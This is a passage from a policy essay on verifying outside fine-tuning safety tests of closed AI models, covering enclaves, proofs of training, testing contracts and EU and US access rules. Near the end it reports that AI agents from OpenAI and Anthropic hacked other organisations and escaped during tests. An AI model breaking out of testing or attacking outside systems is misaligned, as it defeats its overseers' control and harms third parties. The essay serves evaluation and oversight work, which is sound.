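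She still has to know what the software does. If the source code is public and always compiles to exactly the same file, she can compile it herself and compare the hashes. Someone also has to read the code, because an enclave whose software left remote login on would pass attestation, and an administrator could then log in and change the program.

The user has to trust the manufacturer, which keeps the chip's lowest-level software secret and vouches for the chip's signatures. But the computer's owner can cheat only with the manufacturer's help or by finding a flaw in the hardware or software.

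### A fine-tuning job inside an enclave

Suppose a developer agrees to let a biosecurity group fine-tune its new model on 2,000 expert answers. The developer wants to hide the weights from the group, and the group wants to hide its answers and test questions from the developer. They could run the job like this:

1. They agree on a training program, a scoring program and the settings, such as the learning rate and the number of steps. Both sides read the code.
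2. The developer gives the group a hash of the base weights, and the group gives the developer hashes of its answers and questions. Both sign a short document that lists the hashes and settings and states what may leave the enclave.
3. They start an enclave on a machine rented from a cloud company with no stake in the result. Each side asks for a signed statement and checks that the enclave loaded the agreed software.
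4. Each side sends its files over an encrypted connection that ends inside the enclave. The program hashes the files and starts training only if they match the document.
5. The program trains the model, hashes the result and tests it on the group's questions.
6. It releases only the score and a signed record of the hashes and settings. It then deletes the files, or stores the adapter encrypted.

The program has to hash the files itself because the chip's statement covers only the software that it loaded at the start.

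The record is good evidence that this program trained these weights on these answers, and that the resulting model got this score. It settles execution and much of measurement, two of the five claims an outsider might want to verify. A developer couldn't secretly lower the learning rate for dangerous material or answer the questions with the original model, both of which it could do on its own servers.

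The record doesn't show whether the attack was well designed. If both sides agreed to a learning rate a thousand times too small, the enclave would still run the useless job as specified and sign an accurate record of it. Similarly, if the answer key were wrong, the enclave would attest to a wrong score.

Proof of one training run can't rule out others. A developer testing its own model could run fifty attested jobs and publish only one. Registering every job in a public log before training began could reduce suspicion of selective publication, but the developer could still try other attacks on ordinary machines. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) proposes devices for AI chips that could help prove claims about training, for example that a developer ran certain tests at regular intervals. To expose hidden fine-tuning runs, such devices would have to cover essentially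 all the chips the developer could use.

### Linking the test to the model that customers use

The developer could load an old checkpoint into the enclave, and the test record would contain the correct hash for that checkpoint. To link the test to its product, the developer would also have to run the product in enclaves. Each server could then sign a statement giving the hash of the weights it had loaded, and anyone could compare that hash with the one in the test record.

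Companies already offer parts of this. According to *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026), Microsoft's confidential service for running AI models has a publicly verifiable policy that specifies the approved versions of the model, its software and its system prompt. Tinfoil (2026) runs AI models in enclaves, and its customers' software checks each enclave against a public log. Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Paper* sets out principles for designing such a service.

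A signed statement covers only the server that signed it. A company with ten thousand servers could attest a hundred of them and run a different model on the rest, so customers' software would have to check a statement at every connection. The production weights may also differ from the tested file for innocent reasons, such as quantizing the model to save money. This changes the hash, so the developer would have to attest the conversion as well.

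A less demanding check wouldn't require changing the product. Before training starts, the enclave could run a few hundred ordinary prompts through the untouched base weights. The evaluators could then compare the answers with the public model's, using Gao, Liang and Guestrin's statistical test. The developer can't pass this check with the genuine model and then train a weaker one, because the enclave's record shows that the same file went into both steps. A version missing only some specialist knowledge might still pass.

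### The trials in 2024 and 2026

In 2024, the nonprofit OpenMined, which makes software for working with private data, tested an enclave with staff from Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute (then the AI Safety Institute). *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*, by Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues, reports that the test used Nvidia's H100 chip in Microsoft's cloud. GPT-2, a small public model from 2019, stood in for Anthropic's models, and five rows of a public biology dataset stood in for the institute's questions, so there were no real secrets to protect.

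Both sides approved all the code, and the researcher could see the model's full architecture, which a developer would normally want to hide. *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems with Privacy-Enhancing Technologies* (Beers and Toner, 2025) adds that the enclave produced certificates showing that it had run only the approved evaluation code. The paper leaves checks against swapping in an unaudited model for future versions of the system.

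In the second trial, outsiders tested Google's closed model Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite with confidential prompts. *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) announced the trial on August 27, 2026. AVERI, an institute that studies AI auditing, used prompts that the industry group MLCommons had held in reserve and no model had ever processed. The prompts covered subjects such as weapons, cyberattacks and self-harm. Singapore's AI Safety Institute ran a separate test of harmful content relevant to Singapore. According to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*, the evaluators couldn't see the weights, and Google DeepMind couldn't see the prompts or responses.

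The pilot's design includes a way to check code without reading all of it. Each side can black out parts of its program if the hidden parts call only functions from an approved list, none of which can send data out. Google would have had to replace some of Gemini's proprietary software to meet that condition, and the partners decided this was too much work for the project. AVERI therefore accepted code it couldn't fully inspect. Outsiders also couldn't rebuild the enclave's operating system to reproduce its hash.

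*Double Blind Evals* acknowledges that Google's own service signed and verified the attestation. Google also owned the model and ran the cloud, so evaluators had less protection from the developer than an independent host would have given them. The arrangement still protected confidential questions better than an ordinary interface, where Google could have read them.

The technical report describes the setup but gives no safety scores. Its slowdown figure, under 5 percent, comes from an Nvidia article rather than a measurement of the pilot.

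Neither trial involved training a model. Trask and colleagues deliberately limited theirs to generating answers, and the 2026 evaluators sent prompts and collected responses. Both trials are evidence that two organisations can agree on a test and keep their files private from each other, but the harder parts of attested fine-tuning remain untried.

### A design for examining a model's internals

*Securing deep third-party frontier AI evaluations*, a paper from the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), proposes giving evaluators more access. In its design, the model runs in an enclave, and evaluators study its internal activity through a standard "Evaluation Instrumentation Interface" that returns measurements but not the raw weights. A controlled export system limits the risk that someone could extract the model from those measurements. The paper offers three possible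 layouts, which divide trust among the parties differently.

According to the paper, the enclave technology is ready for production, but the evaluation interface is a concrete design that still needs to be implemented and tested. The paper recommends a small pilot facility. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) notes the same gap more generally, between the secure auditing systems that are possible and those in use.

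Part of a similar design has already run on a large open model. *Auditing a frontier model without seeing its weights* (McCann-Sayles and Verma, 2026) describes how Pour Demain, a Brussels think tank, ran GLM-5.1, which has about 744 billion parameters, in an enclave across eight chips, with software that copied out its internal activity. The enclave made this setup about a third slower, mostly because the software forced the main processor to send instructions to the AI chips one at a time, and each transfer between them takes extra time in an enclave.

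Pour Demain's design lets evaluators request input gradients, which show how the output would change if the prompt changed. Fine-tuning requires gradients for the weights and permission to change those weights, so an interface built only for observation would need new commands to support a fine-tuning attack.

### What training needs beyond answering questions

Training in an enclave is possible but moderately slower. In *How does NVIDIA Confidential Computing impact inference and training performance?*, Verma and Drean (2026) fine-tuned two open models on servers with eight Nvidia chips, with and without the enclave.

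| Model and chips | Speed lost when training an adapter | Speed lost when training all the weights |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B, eight H200s | 32.3% | 18.0% |
| Llama 3.3 70B, eight B300s | 29.7% | 21.0% |

These figures come from one run per setting, and Tinfoil, which published them, sells this technology. Verma and Drean explain that calculations inside an AI chip run at nearly full speed and most of the delay comes from moving data and instructions across the chip's protected boundary. Training an adapter slows down more because each step has less calculation to spread the delay over.

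A job that loses 18 to 32 percent of its speed takes about 22 to 48 percent longer. A two-day training run would take two and a half to three days. If each run also needed a day of testing, evaluators with three weeks of access could make five or six attempts in a row instead of seven.

Tinfoil has also worked on training Kimi K2-Thinking in enclaves with Workshop Labs, a company that fine-tunes open models on customers' private data. This may be the closest existing practice to an attested fine-tuning test. The customers' data are secret, but the model's weights are public, so there is no risk of a customer stealing them.

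Fine-tuning a frontier model may take more than one server. A server with eight B300s has a little over two terabytes of memory, which might be enough to train an adapter for a model the size of Inkling 2 Small, whose weights take up 1.2 terabytes. A common method for training all the weights needs about 16 bytes per parameter, or 9.5 terabytes, so it would take at least five such servers. The partners in the Gemini pilot say their next step is clusters of many machines. Trask and colleagues warn that the timing of messages between chips in a cluster could leak information about the model, even if nobody can read the messages.

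When several chips train one model, they exchange partial results and gradients over direct links. Verma and Drean explain that Nvidia's Blackwell chips, such as the B300, encrypt these links, but the older Hopper chips, such as the H200, don't. An eight-chip Hopper enclave therefore gives weaker protection against someone who can physically tap the links.

Ordinary attestation suits a program that both sides have approved in advance, but evaluators improve an attack by changing it after failed runs. *INTCC* (2026), a proposal for interactive work in enclaves, treats the commands a user sends later as a separate security problem. A dishonest user could try to steal data using only permitted commands, without breaking the enclave.

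Approving every change by hand would be slow. In the 2024 trial, agreeing on one computation and running it took 28 minutes and 3 seconds, even with everyone on the same call. Moving files, running the model and returning the result took only 1 minute and 11 seconds of that. At the same pace, approving sixty runs would take about 27 hours of joint meetings. The two sides could instead approve a program that accepts a limited set of commands, much like Tinker's, and let the evaluators change the data and settings within agreed limits. The developer would then have to check what someone could do with any combination of those commands.

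A training program that returned only a score would be very hard to use to steal a model's weights. A score from 0 to 100 with two decimal places can carry about 13 bits of information, so sixty scores could carry about 100 bytes. That is enough to reveal the number of layers in a model but far too little to copy its weights.

But evaluators can't improve an attack much if they see only a score. They also need the loss at each step and some of the trained model's answers. The enclave could automatically release the loss, rounded to a few digits, and up to a fixed number of answers per run. The developer may still want to read those answers first, which would expose some of the evaluators' questions.

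The trained model can also leak secrets. Models sometimes memorise their training data, so a developer that kept the adapter might recover some of the group's expert answers from it. An enclave could enforce the shared control suggested earlier by encrypting the adapter before releasing it.

### How far to trust the hardware

*Attestable Audits* (2025), which describes a prototype for running safety benchmarks in enclaves, mentions several known kinds of attack. In a side-channel attack, the attacker infers secrets from clues such as how long an operation takes. In an active attack, the attacker interferes with the enclave while it runs. Memory aliasing makes two addresses refer to the same place in memory, so an attacker can tamper with protected data through the second address. When researchers discover a flaw, users can reject enclaves that run the affected version, but this doesn't help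 with a flaw only the attacker knows about.

Some attacks on enclaves require physical access to the machine. If the developer hosts the enclave, it has that access, and it is the party evaluators most need protection from. A neutral cloud company would be a better host for evaluators, but the developer would then have to send its encrypted weights to a building it doesn't control.

Experts differ on how ready the technology is. The ICML paper calls it production-ready, but *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) puts the use of enclaves for evaluation one to four years away. It says it is unclear how well enclaves resist attack and suggests that new AI chips might be needed. France's cybersecurity agency, ANSSI, concludes in its *Technical Position Paper on Confidential Computing* (2025) that the technology can't secure an entire system on its own, and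 advises users to remain cautious.

The disagreement is probably partly about which attacker the hardware has to stop. Protecting a company's records from a curious cloud administrator is much easier than protecting a frontier model from a foreign intelligence service. I expect the developer of a frontier model to insist on guards, isolated networks and the other protections of a secure room even if the model ran in an enclave.

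### Checking a training log by repeating parts of it

Evaluators could also verify a run without special chips. In the method called *Proof-of-Learning* (2021), the trainer saves checkpoints throughout the run, along with the data and settings used between them. A verifier picks some of these intervals, repeats the training, and checks whether she reaches the next checkpoint. If the trainer's checkpoint is W and hers is W′, she accepts the interval when the distance between them is small enough:

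‖W − W′‖ ≤ δ

She has to allow some difference, δ, because computers round their results, and the order of a calculation can change the rounding. For instance, a computer using standard 32-bit numbers rounds 100,000,000 + 1 back to 100,000,000. If it then subtracts 100,000,000, it gets 0, but if it subtracts before adding the 1, it gets 1. Different chips add numbers in different orders, and these small differences can grow over thousands of training steps.

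The same margin can also hide cheating. *Proof-of-Learning is Currently More Broken Than You Think* (2022) describes attacks that always produce a false log that can pass the original check. It also finds that proving a better check secure would require solving open problems in the theory of machine learning. According to *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* (2024), a later check resists several known attacks but works only for supervised learning and assumes that models temporarily overfit their training data, which may not always be true. That paper's own method is meant to remove the need for a margin by controlling the differences between chips.

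The original scheme also fits safety testing poorly because it tries to stop someone from faking a run with less computing than an honest run would take. A developer that wants a reassuring result may be willing to do that much computing. It could run a weak attack and produce a valid log of it.

The verifier also needs the base weights to repeat any of the steps, so for a closed model she would need custody of them or an enclave. In an enclave, the chip's signature already shows which program ran, but repeating part of the job on another manufacturer's hardware could still be worthwhile, since a flaw in one kind of chip might not affect the other.

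### Zero-knowledge proofs of training

A zero-knowledge proof would let a developer show that it trained a model correctly without revealing the weights or relying on a trusted chip. The developer first makes a commitment to the weights and data. Like a hash, a commitment fixes the numbers without revealing them, but it also lets the developer prove facts about them later.

The developer then expresses the training step as equations, for example that one grid of numbers, C, is the product of two others, A and B. The software turns each grid into a polynomial, and the evaluator tests the equation at a random point. If C is wrong, the two sides of the equation are different polynomials. Two different polynomials of degree *d* agree at a random point with a probability of at most

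*d* / |F|

where |F| is the number of values that each coordinate of the point can take. In systems of this kind, |F| can be around 10⁷⁶, so a false claim would almost certainly fail. For operations that aren't simple arithmetic, the developer proves that each input and output appears together in a public table.

*zkLoRA* (Liao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) used this approach to prove single steps of adapter training, each on one training example, for open models with up to 13 billion parameters. For the slowest model, OPT-13B, making the proof took 249 seconds on one A100 chip, and preparing the commitments took another 554 seconds. Checking the proof took less than four seconds.

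At 803 seconds per example, proving a run that makes three passes through 5,000 examples would take 139 days on one such chip. Many chips could share the work, and larger batches might reduce the time per example. But a model of Inkling 2 Small's size has about 46 times as many parameters, and a credible test might need sixty runs. Reinforcement learning would also require proving how the model generated its attempts.

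*zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) says that proving the full training of a large language model takes too much computation to be practical. It cites an earlier system, Kaizen, which needed about 15 minutes per training step for VGG-11, an image-recognition network. *zkLLMPoT* instead proves the finished model's loss on test texts. The developer commits to the weights before the auditor chooses the texts, so the developer can't adjust the model to suit them.

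| System | What it proves | Largest model | Time to make the proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kaizen (2024) | A training step | VGG-11 | About 15 minutes |
| Liao and colleagues (2025) | An adapter-training step on one example | 13 billion parameters | Up to 249 seconds, plus 554 for commitments |
| Liang and colleagues (2026) | The loss of a finished model | 13 billion parameters | 131 seconds for the operations covered |

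The 131 seconds covers the main operations on 512-token text, not a complete proof. The method works on a copy of the weights converted to whole numbers, so it proves the loss of a slightly different model from the one that normally runs. The auditor also has to know the architecture, which a frontier developer may want to keep secret. The developer sees the test texts.

In a safety test, the method of Liang and colleagues is better at showing that a model can do something than that it can't. A developer could deliberately train a model badly, commit to the resulting model and truthfully prove that it did poorly on an auditor's biology questions. For that poor score to be informative, the developer would also have to prove how it trained the model, a computationally intensive step that the method avoids.

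## Contracts, publication rights and legal powers over access

When evaluators work by invitation, the developer chooses which model they can train, how long they have and what they can publish, and it can refuse a request without giving a reason. The test is therefore not independent, even with perfect proof of the training run. A good contract limits the developer's choices before the work starts, and in the European Union a regulator can now override some of them.

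### What a testing agreement should cover

Suppose an evaluator has four weeks of access to a privileged endpoint. She makes 15 supervised training runs, and none produces a dangerous model. Halfway through, she asks to use reinforcement learning and the developer refuses. If her contract lets her publish all of this, readers will know that the null result covers only supervised training. If she can publish only the best score, they will probably draw stronger conclusions from it than it supports.

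An outside evaluator's right to describe a test's limits may be the most important term in her agreement with the developer. It should cover at least the training methods she could use, the number of runs, the computing budget and any requests the developer refused.

METR had a partial right to publish when it investigated the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI agreed at the outset that METR could give a general description of the work's scope and terms, but OpenAI could remove any other non-public information. OpenAI also commented on matters other than confidentiality, and METR changed some of the report's structure, emphasis and tone in response. Such changes are normal in editing, but readers can't tell which passages changed because of OpenAI's comments.

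A nondisclosure agreement keeps trade secrets out of a report, but readers may need some of those secrets to judge a fine-tuning test. OpenAI cut some figures from METR's report, along with context about how it had trained and used the main model in the attack. A company could likewise cut the number of training steps or the size of the adapter from a report on fine-tuning. The evaluator could give ranges instead, such as "between 10 and 20 runs of at least 500 steps each", so that readers can see roughly how hard the evaluator tried without learning much about the company's methods.

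The case for secrecy is stronger when an attack succeeds, because someone who stole the model could reuse the recipe. The evaluator should agree to withhold the recipe, but she shouldn't have to hide that the attack worked.

Some agreements also let the developer review a report before publication, as METR's did for gpt-oss. A right to check for secrets and factual errors does little harm if it has a deadline, but a veto does much more. Suppose evaluators finish 20 tests, of which 6 find a dangerous ability. If the developer approves every null result and blocks half of the alarming ones, the public sees 17 reports, 3 of them alarming, and the rate of dangerous findings appears to be 18 percent instead of 30 percent. Readers who know about the veto would have to discount every null result, including the accurate ones.

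OpenAI values outside assessments partly because they keep a company from just confirming its own beliefs. A company that stops unwelcome reports from being published can still use them to check its beliefs, but the public can't use them to check the company's claims.

An evaluator's fee can also influence her, especially if she hopes for another contract. But in fine-tuning tests, the computing budget may matter more than the fee, because even an unpaid evaluator has to train the model on the developer's machines. During METR's three visits, OpenAI raised the limit on METR's use of its models from 40 million tokens a minute to 180 million and then to 400 million. The final limit would have cut a ten-hour job to one hour. OpenAI was generous, but a developer could set a limit that allows only three training runs, so the contract should guarantee a computing budget.

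The evaluator will want the developer to delete her expert answers and test questions, and the developer will want her to delete its confidential information. But if she has to delete all the transcripts, she can't check them when a critic questions her scoring a year later. The two sides could leave an encrypted copy with a third party that releases it only if both agree or a regulator asks for it.

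These terms don't help much if the developer refuses access altogether. A private evaluator can then withdraw or, if she hasn't signed away the right, publicly report the refusal.

### Employees who deal with evaluators

Outside evaluators also depend on people inside the company to find data, explain unfamiliar software and answer questions. A dispute at OpenAI has raised doubts about how freely those people can talk.

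OpenAI dismissed three safety staff, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang, around the start of October 2026. According to *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026), Korbak and Balesni had worked on the company's Hugging Face investigation, and Korbak was METR's technical point of contact.

Korbak said OpenAI told him, verbally but not in writing, that it was firing him because of how he had communicated with METR. He replied publicly that talking to METR was his job. Wang said the company's stated reason was that she had accessed an executive's email. She said OpenAI had given her that access for recruiting and that she had asked IT to remove it. Balesni believed the company had fired all three for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests.

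OpenAI disputes this. ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) reports the company's statement that an investigation had found violations of clear policies on handling sensitive information, and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out." OpenAI told Fortune that it had found a pattern of misconduct, and did not link the dismissals to METR or the Hugging Face incident. It hasn't published what the specific violations were.

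In a joint letter, the three denied foul play in their dealings with METR and leaking concerns about OpenAI's Astra model to the press. They also feared that OpenAI might use the dismissals to justify ending its work with METR or giving outside auditors much narrower access.

Outsiders can't tell from these accounts who is right. Employees could have broken a legitimate rule while helping an evaluator, but a company could also use such a rule to get rid of people it found inconvenient. Either way, an engineer who has watched colleagues lose their jobs may hesitate to tell an evaluator that the learning rate is far too low. A contract could reduce that hesitation by naming the staff who will support the test and listing what they can share without asking permission. The list might include training settings, error logs and known software faults.

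### What the European Code of Practice promises

The European Union's AI Act imposes duties on companies that offer general-purpose AI models, with extra duties for the most advanced ones. The European Commission, the EU's executive, enforces these rules through its AI Office. Companies can show that they comply by following a voluntary code written by independent experts. The Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI among the signatories. xAI has signed only the chapter on safety and security. Meta and Thinking Machines Lab aren't on the list, so they would have to show compliance in another way.

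The safety chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, written by Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, treats fine-tuning as a normal part of testing. Under Appendix 3.2, companies must use state-of-the-art methods, such as fine-tuning, to avoid underestimating a model and to reduce the risk that it deceives its testers. They must also at least match the elicitation abilities of the attackers in their risk scenarios. Under Appendix 3.3, tests of safeguards should include adversarial pressure, such as fine-tuning attacks.

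The appendices on access are less explicit. Appendix 3.4 entitles testing teams to "adequate access", which can include the model's internal activity, gradients, output probabilities, chain of thought and helpful-only version. Appendix 3.5 extends this to independent outside evaluators. Neither mentions fine-tuning, which is slightly odd because a full set of gradients reveals more about the weights than a hosted fine-tuning job does.

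An evaluator could argue that the Code implies a right to fine-tune. Outside evaluators have to follow Appendix 3, which recommends fine-tuning (Appendix 3.2), and their access is hardly adequate if they can't use that method. The Code's introduction also says the Code should be interpreted in light of its purpose, which is to assess and reduce serious risks.

A developer could reply that fine-tuning is only an example and that its own staff can do it. It could also point to Appendix 3.4, which lets companies consider the security risks of deeper access. The evaluator has the better argument when the risk scenario includes someone who can fine-tune the model. But the developer writes the scenarios, so it can weaken that argument by assuming a less skilled attacker, as Meta did for its Code World Model.

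The Code is more useful on the conditions of a test. It gives 20 business days as an adequate minimum for most evaluations. Those four weeks would fit about nine consecutive three-day fine-tuning attempts, but they also have to cover preparation and analysis. OpenAI and Google DeepMind, whose parent company signed the Code, had reported giving evaluators at most two to three weeks of continuous access. This isn't necessarily a breach, since evaluators can prepare before their access begins. The Code also commits signatories to provide enough computing power to repeat runs, and engineering help to find software faults that make a model look weak.

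Developers can't store or analyse an outside evaluator's inputs and outputs without her express permission. This would protect her expert answers and test questions, but the developer may want to record everything on a privileged endpoint for security. The contract would have to specify which records she allows.

Measure 3.5 of the Code covers testing after a model's release. Companies must give an adequate number of outside evaluators free access to the most capable version on the market and to the version with the fewest safeguards. They can provide this access through an interface, on their premises, on hardware that they supply, or by publishing the weights. A fine-tuning test could use any of these routes, but the Code again describes which versions evaluators can examine and doesn't mention training those versions.

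Under Measure 3.5, a company also can't delay publication of findings for more than 30 business days after learning of them, unless a longer delay is exceptionally necessary, for instance because disclosure would materially increase the risk. Nor can it retaliate against evaluators who follow certain rules, one of which forbids intentional activities that pose a significant risk to public safety. An evaluator who plans to train a model to give better advice on weapons should first get written confirmation that the company doesn't consider the test such an activity.

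A company can skip outside testing before release if the new model is about as safe as an earlier one that met the Code's conditions, or if the company searched early for qualified evaluators and found none. It must justify skipping the tests to the AI Office. It must also report what access its own staff and outside evaluators received, so officials could notice if only the company's staff had fine-tuned the model. The public might not find out, because companies publish summaries of these reports only where that is necessary to assess or reduce the risk.

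### What the Commission can demand

The Commission's powers go much further than the Code. Under *Article 92* of the AI Act, the AI Office can evaluate a model to check whether its developer is complying with the Act, if the information it has already gathered is insufficient. It can also evaluate one of the most advanced models to investigate a serious risk to the EU as a whole. The Commission can appoint independent experts to carry out these evaluations.

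Article 2 of *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) lets the European Commission request access through an interface, as well as access to the company's internal systems, the source code, the weights and the computers that host the model. The Commission can also ask to inspect and modify the system's state while using it. The request can include every level of access that the developer's employees have.

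Article 2 doesn't mention fine-tuning, but a developer's employees routinely fine-tune its models, so the power appears to cover it. The access has to suit the purpose of the evaluation. To find out what a thief could do with a stolen model, the Commission would almost certainly need some form of training. A developer would have a better case for refusing fine-tuning access if the Commission were checking whether its published user policy was accurate.

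The developer must also make sure that no technical or other constraint materially impedes an appropriate evaluation. A filter that rejected harmful training data would probably be such a constraint. The Commission can also set minimum speeds, which would stop a developer from offering unrestricted training that is too slow to be useful. It can require the developer to switch off logging of the Commission's activity as far as necessary to keep the evaluation confidential and sound.

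| Arrangement | Could the Commission demand it? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Privileged fine-tuning endpoint | Probably, at least where employees already have one | Article 2 covers interfaces and employee-level access |
| Work on the developer's premises | Yes, in substance | It covers internal systems, weights and hosting computers |
| Attack run by the developer | Probably not under Article 2 | It covers access, not work by the developer's staff |
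| Copy of the weights on the evaluators' machines | Unclear | It covers access to the weights but doesn't specify where |

A developer that has no suitable endpoint might dispute whether Article 2, which requires it to provide access, also requires it to build new software. The AI Office can hold a "structured dialogue" with the developer before requesting access. That dialogue covers the company's internal testing, so the Commission could use it to ask about attacks that the developer runs itself. A developer might offer to run an attack to avoid a more intrusive evaluation.

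If a developer refuses access, the Commission can fine it up to 3 percent of its global turnover or €15 million, according to Stan's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (2026). In urgent cases, the Commission can also keep a model off the market while it investigates, if there is a risk of serious damage and initial evidence that the developer broke the law.

These powers belong only to the Commission and the experts it appoints. METR couldn't invoke Article 2 to get a fine-tuning endpoint for its own research. It might also be hard to appoint as an expert, because the Commission has to consider any contracts an expert had with the developer or any other AI provider over at least the previous 12 months. Such contracts don't automatically disqualify an expert, but many of the people who know how to test frontier models learned by working with the companies. The Commission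 must also consider whether it has appointed the expert before.

The regulation also doesn't require anyone to publish the results. The Commission must protect business secrets, although it can disclose information that a company considers confidential if there is an overriding interest in disclosure. Officials could therefore conclude from a fine-tuning test that a model is dangerous, or fairly safe, without the public seeing any evidence.

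The Commission has not publicly used its power to demand access to a model. In October 2026, it sent OpenAI and Anthropic requests for information after their AI agents hacked other organisations. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), relaying a report by Euronews, says that the questions covered security, outside evaluation and monitoring, and that the AI Office had found the companies' voluntary disclosures insufficient. On December 6, Stanciuc's *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (2026) quoted a spokesperson as saying that the Commission had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the replies. The Commission could open formal investigations in December or January, but it could do so without evaluating a model.

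The AI Act exempts research, and both companies' agents escaped during tests, so the companies may argue that the Act doesn't cover these incidents. Lawyers disagree about how far the exemption extends (Constantin, 2026, *‘AI must remain under human direction’*). Its scope also matters for fine-tuning tests. Evaluators would ideally attack a model before its release, when the developer could still change its plans, but that is also when the developer can most plausibly call the model a research project.

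### American rules on outside audits

None of the four main American measures appears to give outsiders a right to fine-tune a model.

On December 3, 2026, the White House said that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to hire outside auditors by December 31. The agreement follows from a voluntary accord signed in September. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due by the end of January 2027. Auditors could check such controls without any access to a model, for example by confirming that a company followed its own testing procedure.

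Illinois's SB 315 will require annual independent audits of large frontier developers from 2028, but it doesn't require developers to let auditors train their models. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, mainly require developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents. An evaluator who wants to fine-tune a closed model in the United States still has to negotiate for access.

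### Objections to compulsory access

Developers have good reason to worry about theft when a law gives outsiders access to their systems. Under the European rules, the Commission can request access to the weights and also have logs switched off. A developer that complied with both requests might not be able to tell afterwards whether someone had copied its model.

Evaluators can reply that the Commission can switch off logs only as far as necessary, and that its experts must maintain proper security. The developer could also protect the weights without watching the experts' work, by using the slow connection that Tlaie and Farrell recommend. The experts could still take out their results, and the connection wouldn't record what they typed.

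Developers also worry that an expert might later work for a competitor. The Commission's experts must keep what they learn confidential, and a developer can object to an appointment if it doubts an expert's independence or qualifications. But the regulation doesn't restrict which jobs the experts take afterwards. It does require outside lawyers and technical advisers who see unredacted files on behalf of an accused company to report certain later jobs in the industry for three years. A similar rule for the experts would improve the regulation and be easy to add.

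Supporting evaluators takes engineers away from other work, as Charnock and colleagues warned, and a test just before release could delay a product. This is a fair objection to testing every minor update, but a much weaker one to testing a new flagship model, especially since the developer should already have most of the software.

The prospect of compulsory inspection might also lead companies to share only what the law requires. But evaluators with a legal right of access have less reason to soften a report in the hope of being invited back.

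A legal right of access doesn't guarantee the developer's help, though. The Commission's experts could have the right to train a model on the developer's machines and still spend two weeks working out why the loss won't fall. An engineer who knew the system might solve the problem in an hour, but Article 2 entitles the experts to access and doesn't mention engineering help. An invited evaluator working with a cooperative developer could therefore run a stronger attack than experts relying on a legal right.
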